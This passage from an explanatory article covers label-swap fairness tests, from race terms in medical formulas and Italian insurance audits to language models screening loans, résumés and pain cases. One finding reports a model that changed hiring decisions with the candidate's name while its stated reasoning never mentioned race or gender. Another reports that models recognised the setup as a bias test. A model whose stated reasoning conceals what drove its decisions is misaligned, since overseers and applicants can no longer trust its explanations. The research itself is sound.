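People who favor keeping useful labels, including race, can argue that a patient needs an accurate estimate more than one that matches another patient's. Doctors also use GFR to set drug doses, so an underestimate could leave a Black patient with too little of a drug. Chakradeo and colleagues mention American research suggesting that breast screening would need to start ten years earlier for Black women than for White women to achieve similar detection rates. A single starting age would treat women whose records differ only in race the same way, but it would find fewer cancers among Black women.

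The opposing argument is that a group average can be badly wrong for an individual. The kidney equation raised every Black patient's estimate by 16%, including patients with little muscle. A label can also predict an outcome because of how society treats the group, and a score that uses the label may then add to the group's disadvantage. Chakradeo and colleagues describe a calculator from 2007 that estimated a woman's chance of a safe vaginal birth after a caesarean. It gave African American and Hispanic women a lower chance of success, which steered more of them towards another caesarean. The differences in outcomes between groups probably reflected income, education and insurance. The calculator's developers removed race from it in 2021.

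Vasan and van den Heuvel list conditions that scientists have proposed for including race in a clinical formula. There should be strong evidence that race plays a causal role in the disease, including it should reduce harm to the group at greater risk, and no other feasible method should achieve the same benefit. The formula should also accommodate patients who reject racial categories. The pooled cohort equations appear to fail these conditions, since PREVENT predicts better without race. It is less clear whether the kidney multiplier fails them. In 2009 it corrected a real average error, but wider use of cystatin C would remove the need for it. Similarly, the sex term in the kidney equation stands in for muscle, so a cheap direct measure of muscle would weaken the case for the term.

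Vasan and van den Heuvel suggest that doctors who still have to use a score with a race term run the label test for each patient. The calculator would show the patient's risk under both races and warn the doctor when the two differ by more than 2.5 percentage points or by a factor of 1.5. The choice of label hardly matters if both results are 3% or both are 15%, but if they are 6% and 9%, the doctor knows that the recommendation depends on race and can look for other evidence.

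### Relabelled patients in an emergency department

A relabelling study can also hide the effect it is meant to measure. In *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) used 173,856 visits to a Texas emergency department to predict which patients would wait 30 minutes or more after triage. Their model combined many decision trees and included sex, ethnicity and insurance status among its inputs, and they held out 30% of the data for testing. The model missed 24% of the long waits among men and 18% among women. It missed 24% among White patients and 15% among Hispanic patients.

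Wang and colleagues then changed women to men, Black and Hispanic patients to White, and uninsured patients to insured, one change at a time. They report that the rate of missed long waits improved in every case, but in their published figures the rate is 21% both for the original records and after each change.

The error rate can stay the same even when predictions change, because the long waits that the model newly catches can offset those it newly misses. Wang and colleagues had both predictions for each patient, so they could have counted the changes, but they published only the averages.

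They describe the analysis as a test of counterfactual fairness, but it was a column swap because they kept all other features unchanged. A Hispanic patient relabelled as White could still have "Spanish" recorded as their language.

Tests of this kind are rare in health research. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies that tried to make clinical algorithms less biased. All 35 used group measures to judge success, and none used an individual measure. Four removed a protected attribute from the model and five included one on purpose, but none counted how many patients' predictions depended on it.

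Gadhoumi and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer group measures because individual and counterfactual measures require modelling situations that nobody can observe. Counterfactual fairness does require this, but a column swap only requires running the model a second time with the group label changed.

The review covers work only up to November 2022, but there is little sign of change in later work. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness measures, 61 of which compared groups. They excluded causal measures that require counterfactual predictions, so there are somewhat more than two individual measures in total.

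### Car insurance quotes in Italy

Outsiders can run a label test without seeing the model if they can submit applications. For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues requested quotes for 2,160 invented drivers from a popular comparison website in July 2020. They sent the requests in blocks of 12, in random order within each block. The requests in a block were identical except for the driver's gender (male or female) and birthplace (Milan, Rome, Naples, Romania, Ghana or Laos).

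Insurance prices can change from one hour to the next for reasons unrelated to the driver. Fabris and colleagues therefore repeated the first request at the end of 71 of the 180 blocks to measure how much two quotes differ when nothing about the driver has changed. An auditor who can run a frozen model directly doesn't need these repeats.

In *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 requests. They added attributes such as education and replaced the foreign birthplaces with Morocco and China. The table compares the average of the five cheapest quotes for each driver. A positive median means the change raised the price.

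| Change to the driver | 2020: pairs within €5 | 2020: median change | 2024: pairs within €5 | 2024: median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated request) | 89% | €0 | 98% | €0 |
| Male to female | 39% | €0 | 78% | €0 |
| Milan to Rome | 5% | +€7 | 71% | +€2 |
| Milan to Naples | 6% | +€53 | 4% | +€113 |
| Milan to Romania | 9% | +€39 | not tested | not tested |
| Milan to Ghana | 5% | +€84 | not tested | not tested |
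| Milan to Laos | 6% | +€78 | not tested | not tested |
| Milan to Morocco | not tested | not tested | 0% | +€252 |
| Milan to China | not tested | not tested | 4% | +€128 |

Gender had a median effect of zero in both audits, but an auditor who looked only at the median would have missed large price differences between matched drivers. In 2020, changing the driver's gender moved the price by more than €5 in 61% of pairs. One woman in twenty would have paid at least €187 more than the matching man, and another one in twenty at least €173 less.

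When birthplace changed a quote, it mostly raised the price for drivers born outside Milan. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos paid €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The two audits used different driver profiles and quotes from a different number of companies, so the table is not good evidence that gender mattered less by 2024 or that foreign birth mattered more.

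Some of the differences arose because the website showed different insurers to different drivers. Fabris and colleagues looked at the 5% of gender pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote compared worst with the man's. In 84% of these, the company that gave the man his best price did not appear in the woman's results. The audit therefore tested the whole service, including which quotes it showed. When Fabris and colleagues collected quotes directly from one insurer's website, gender and birthplace also affected the price.

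Insurers might defend using birthplace as doctors defended using race, on the grounds that it improves prediction. One company told Italian regulators that it used birthplace as a clue to where a driver had learned to drive. This defence requires data, but only an estimated 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, and Fabris and colleagues point out that few insurers could have had more than a few tens of Laotian-born customers. They suspect that the surcharge came from somebody's judgement and not from statistics. Four of the nine companies appeared to use neither gender nor birthplace, so insurers can evidently do business without them.

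### What the law forbids

European law doesn't allow insurers to price by gender, even when doing so is accurate. Under a 2004 directive, using gender as a factor must not result in different premiums for individuals, and the European Court of Justice confirmed this in 2011. Fabris and colleagues express the rule as a requirement of exact prediction consistency.

The rules on indirect differences are looser. Fabris and colleagues explain that official guidelines let insurers charge more for powerful engines, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, because such differences can be lawful if the insurer can justify them. Insurers may also collect and store a customer's gender for purposes such as monitoring their mix of customers. Swapping the gender column is therefore a good test of the ban on direct use, but it can't show whether an indirect difference is justified.

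The rules on origin developed separately. In 2010 a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued his insurer for quoting him a 30% surcharge because of his citizenship. Italy's anti-discrimination office then asked insurers to charge Italians and foreigners the same, and in 2014 the insurance regulator asked them to stop using country of birth. Both were recommendations, which may help explain why the audits still found large gaps. Rondina and colleagues add that a 2021 EU directive forbids surcharges based on nationality. Nationality and birthplace can differ, since an Italian citizen may have been born in Morocco.

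In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, national origin or marital status, among other characteristics. The Act also covers age, but a statistically sound credit score may include it as long as the score doesn't penalise applicants for being 62 or older. A lender that marked women down by seven points would break the law even if the seven points were accurate. Separate approval thresholds for men and women would generally be illegal too, even if the lender meant to help women.

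Neutral rules with unequal results are more contested in US lending. The regulation that implements the Act long recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed one group disproportionately without a sufficient business reason. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove that test while keeping the ban on treating applicants differently because of their group. Under such a rule, a lender that deleted the sex column but relied on seemingly neutral proxies for sex would face a much lower risk of liability under the Act, unless somebody could show that it chose the proxies to discriminate.

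## Language models that judge people

A bank could also replace the scoring formula with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then give it the whole application and ask, "Should we approve this loan?" The model takes text as input instead of columns, so an auditor writes a template with blanks for the person's group, fills them with different groups, and compares the answers.

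*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for these tests. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a language model draft decision questions on subjects from mortgages to parole. They kept 70 in which "yes" was the good outcome for the person being judged. They then filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which produced 9,450 prompts.

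A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. An auditor can therefore read the probability of "yes" before the model writes anything. Some of the probability goes to tokens other than "yes" and "no", so Tamkin and colleagues rescale it:

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.74 and "no" 0.21, p is 0.78. This is the chance that the model answers "yes", not an estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying. Tamkin and colleagues convert p to log-odds and report each group's average difference from a white 60-year-old man. A difference of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

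Some providers don't reveal the probability of "yes", and if the model writes out its reasoning first, that probability also depends on what it happened to write. In either case, the auditor has to ask the same question many times and calculate the share of "yes" answers. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes "decision models" that avoid this by returning the probabilities of a fixed set of options, though the names of the options can affect the result.

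### Separating the label from random variation

Suppose a model approves the applicant's loan 78% of the time when the application says "man" and 71% of the time when it says "woman". An auditor who asks once about each version will get two different answers with probability

0.78 × 0.29 + 0.22 × 0.71 = 38.2%

Most of these changes have nothing to do with sex. Two answers about the man's version would differ 34.3% of the time, and two answers about the woman's version 41.2% of the time, which averages 37.75%. The label adds only 0.49 percentage points, the square of the seven-point gap (0.07²). Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Instability Floors* that, for any yes-or-no answer, the expected share of changed answers is the average rate of random disagreement under the two labels plus the square of the label's effect.

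The average matters because an auditor who measured random disagreement only on the man's version would attribute almost four points to sex, while one who measured it only on the woman's version would find fewer changes than expected by chance.

The direction of the changes is much more informative. The model approves only the man's version 22.6% of the time and only the woman's version 15.6% of the time, which accounts for the full seven-point gap. Across 1,000 independent applications with the same probabilities, the auditor would expect about 226 changes in one direction and 156 in the other, which McNemar's test would easily distinguish from chance. Across 100 applications, the expected split of about 23 to 16 could easily be due to chance. To measure the gap for one applicant, the auditor could collect 1,000 answers to each version, for a margin of error of about four points. With 100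 answers to each, the margin would be about 12 points.

Random disagreement can be large. Bellibatlu and colleagues had language models make a series of clinical decisions about 16 invented patients, repeating each case unchanged up to ten times. In their main model, 8.7% of pairs of answers differed. Across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a floor measured on one model is a poor estimate for another.

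Auditors often try to remove the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. This worked for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model they reached over the internet still gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs. A temperature of zero also amounts to a threshold of one half, so a label that lowered the chance of "yes" from 95% to 60% would not change any answers.

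### From short descriptions to realistic hiring prompts

Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people of every non-white group over a 60-year-old white man, and disfavoured people older than 60. They suggest that the people who rated answers during training may have had unusual preferences, or that training against racism and sexism may have gone too far, but they could not test either explanation. Rewriting the questions as bullet points, in emotional language or with typing errors changed the size of the gaps but not the overall pattern.

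Simple instructions worked well. For example, telling the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics, and asking it to decide as if they had been removed from the profile, cut the average gap to about 0.15 in log-odds. A gap of that size changes a probability by at most four percentage points. The new answers still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model was not just giving everyone the same answer.

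Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions stop working when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They took real résumés from people in information technology, varied the names, and always included one of four instructions against bias. With a short prompt, the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews six to nine percentage points more often than White ones. The gap for the smaller Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points.

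Asking the three larger systems to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds, even though those phrases had seemed a likely cause.

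An auditor who read the models' written reasoning without comparing their decisions would have missed the effect of changing the name. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### What the 2026 audits found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the closest equivalent of the original résumé experiment. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real job advertisements and asked 14 models whether to call each candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or White. The table shows five of the models, with the last column calculated from the published counts.

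| Model | Released | White minus Black callback rate | Male minus female callback rate | Decisions that changed with the race of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | +1.92 points | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points | −0.84 points | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 points | −0.68 points | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points | +0.11 points | 7.4% |
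| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 points | −0.18 points | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5 was the only one of the 14 models that favoured White names. The later models either favoured Black names or had a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The results for gender followed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text. This explanation is plausible, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the training.

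The last column shows that the models with no average gap still changed some decisions when only the name changed. GPT-5.4-mini called 871 candidates only under the White name and 904 only under the Black name. These counts nearly cancel out in the average, but together they are a larger share of decisions than the name changed in GPT-3.5. GPT-oss-120b called few candidates, and in about 60% of the pairs where it called anyone, it called only one of two people with identical qualifications.

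Some of these changes may be random. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and assumed that this made every decision repeatable, so they did not measure how often the same résumé would get a different decision. Some names may also have affected decisions for reasons unrelated to race.

Two other audits found almost no differences between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 names on each of 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of comparisons. The models' shortlisting rates for Black and White job applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

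In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some of which differed only in whether the model reasoned first. They asked the models how much pain a patient was in and whether to prescribe an opioid, stating the patient's race and sex in some prompts and using names in others. Where the software allowed it, they gave both versions of a case the same random seed, a number that fixes the random draws, to reduce differences due to chance. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although about 70 would be expected to pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance.

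The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid decisions. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, the data showed that nearly every gap in the ratings was less than a quarter of a point out of ten. The smaller of the two studies could have missed a gap of 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. The same white male patients got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration.

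### Why the results disagree

The age of the model explains some of the disagreement, as the GPT-3.5 results show, but not all of it. Two audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. In Gao and colleagues' audit, it called candidates with Black names about one percentage point more often. In Vohra and Ravikiran's, it rated them very slightly higher, by an amount that could be chance. The number of different cases may matter, because 12 applications may include few that are close to the threshold, while thousands of job advertisements supply many.

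The wording around the application can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download and varied the language of the job advertisement. Assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered those of non-White candidates. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite. The result also differs from that of Tamkin and colleagues, who found that Claude 2.0 kept its usual pattern when they added phrases such as "clean-cut all-American type".

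Stating the group explicitly doesn't settle the direction of the gap either. *Linguistic Triggers* identified the explicit label as the main cause of its gaps. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) also used explicit labels. Its loan prompt gives the applicant's race, gender, age, citizenship and education in one sentence, and the group in its title received the lowest ratings. Such a prompt tests a combination of labels, including education, which many lenders would consider relevant.

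Whether a test detects bias can also depend on whether the model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. If removing qualifications doesn't change a yes-or-no answer, changing the name is unlikely to change it, so equal callback rates from such a model are weak evidence of fairness.

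### Names and stated labels

A stated label such as "Black woman" is the closest equivalent of a column swap. It leaves no doubt about the group, but few real applications contain such a phrase. Names are more realistic, and they are often the only signal an employer has. But besides social class, a name often suggests age and region, because first names go in and out of fashion and vary from place to place. An audit with one name per group can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of that particular name. Young and Matthews therefore used two names per group in their own cases and ten in the others.

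Models may also fail to connect a name with a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. When they asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from a stated label, but only 9% to 36% from a first name, depending on the list of names.

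This can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model raises its approval rate by ten points for anyone it identifies as Black. If it identifies 36% of people with Black names as Black, and nobody with a White name, a name test will show a gap of only 3.6 points. This may partly explain why Claude 2.0 showed smaller gaps for names than for labels. The small gaps in the 2026 name audits therefore don't rule out larger ones when an application states the person's race. Young and Matthews tested stated labels and found no gap, but only for pain.

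Tonneau and colleagues compared names and labels with two other signals of race, African American dialect and the history of an earlier conversation. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type they examined, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. The study covered people asking for advice on their own behalf, so the result may not apply to screening. Dialect also changes the wording of the request. One model never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet its answers differed most between dialect and standard English.

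Indian surnames can signal caste. Roy and colleagues compared surnames from officially disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames and found no overall difference in scores, but some individual scores were far apart. One model gave a weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, although the full résumé had scored 85 under both. In other cases the surname from a disadvantaged group scored higher. Roy and colleagues picked out these cases after seeing the results, and with 80 names tested on every résumé, some large differences would appear by chance.

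### Changing the model from the inside

Deleting names from résumés may not prevent bias, because other details can also reveal a candidate's group. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that models could recover a candidate's sociocultural background about three quarters of the time from résumés without identifying details, even when every version listed the same languages. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership in a college alumni group. The models they tested favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

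Since neither deletion nor instructions were reliable, they edited the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model calculates between reading a prompt and answering it. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on prompts about people of two groups, and find the direction u in which their average activations differ.
2. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction.
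3. While the model reads a new application, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If White names average 3 along the direction and Black names average −1, the edit sets the value to 1 for everyone. The model then can't use that direction to tell the groups apart, although other information about race may remain.

In the realistic prompts, this edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 percentage points and most to below one. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using other prompts. That suggests the models were responding at least partly to race, not only to the colleges' prestige. On a standard test of general knowledge, the edited models scored between 0.1 and 3.7 points lower. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't make this kind of edit, because the edit requires access to the model's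 internals.

The method may not work as well for other tasks. When *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed a gender direction from models that recommend books and films, the recommendations for men and women differed more than before. An auditor should therefore repeat the label test after any such edit.

A model's outputs can also be equal across groups while its internal signals differ. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant difference in hiring rates between groups, although internal signals that affect hiring did differ. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found a similar pattern for mortgage applications and could change decisions by amplifying the internal difference. This difference doesn't make the equal decisions unfair, since only the decisions affect applicants, but it gives a bank reason to repeat the test whenever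 it rewrites the prompt or trains the model further.

### Templates and decisions in actual use

An employer may use several models in sequence. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism sometimes varied with the name. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, those decisions were unstable in both directions, which a comparison of average hiring rates could miss. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests models that can request more information before deciding, and a name could also affect those requests.

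Most templates show the model one person at a time, but employers also compare applicants with each other. In two studies where models made such comparisons, the order of the applicants affected the results. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference they measured. Roy and colleagues found that models comparing two résumés chose the stronger one more often when it came second.

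A tie in a side-by-side test of identical applications also can't show how a model would rank real applicants, who are never identical. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, the models always ranked them equal. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of bias 89% of the time, but they almost never suggested this when shown a single application. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may simply reflect identical content.

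Tamkin and colleagues tested only the model's answer, but a person often makes the final decision. A recruiter might correct a biased recommendation or follow it. Roy and colleagues cite experimental evidence that biased recommendations change the decisions of the people who review them.

Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. To establish what Workday's software did, an auditor would need the software itself, the settings employers chose and the applications people sent. Testing a public model with invented résumés can't establish this.
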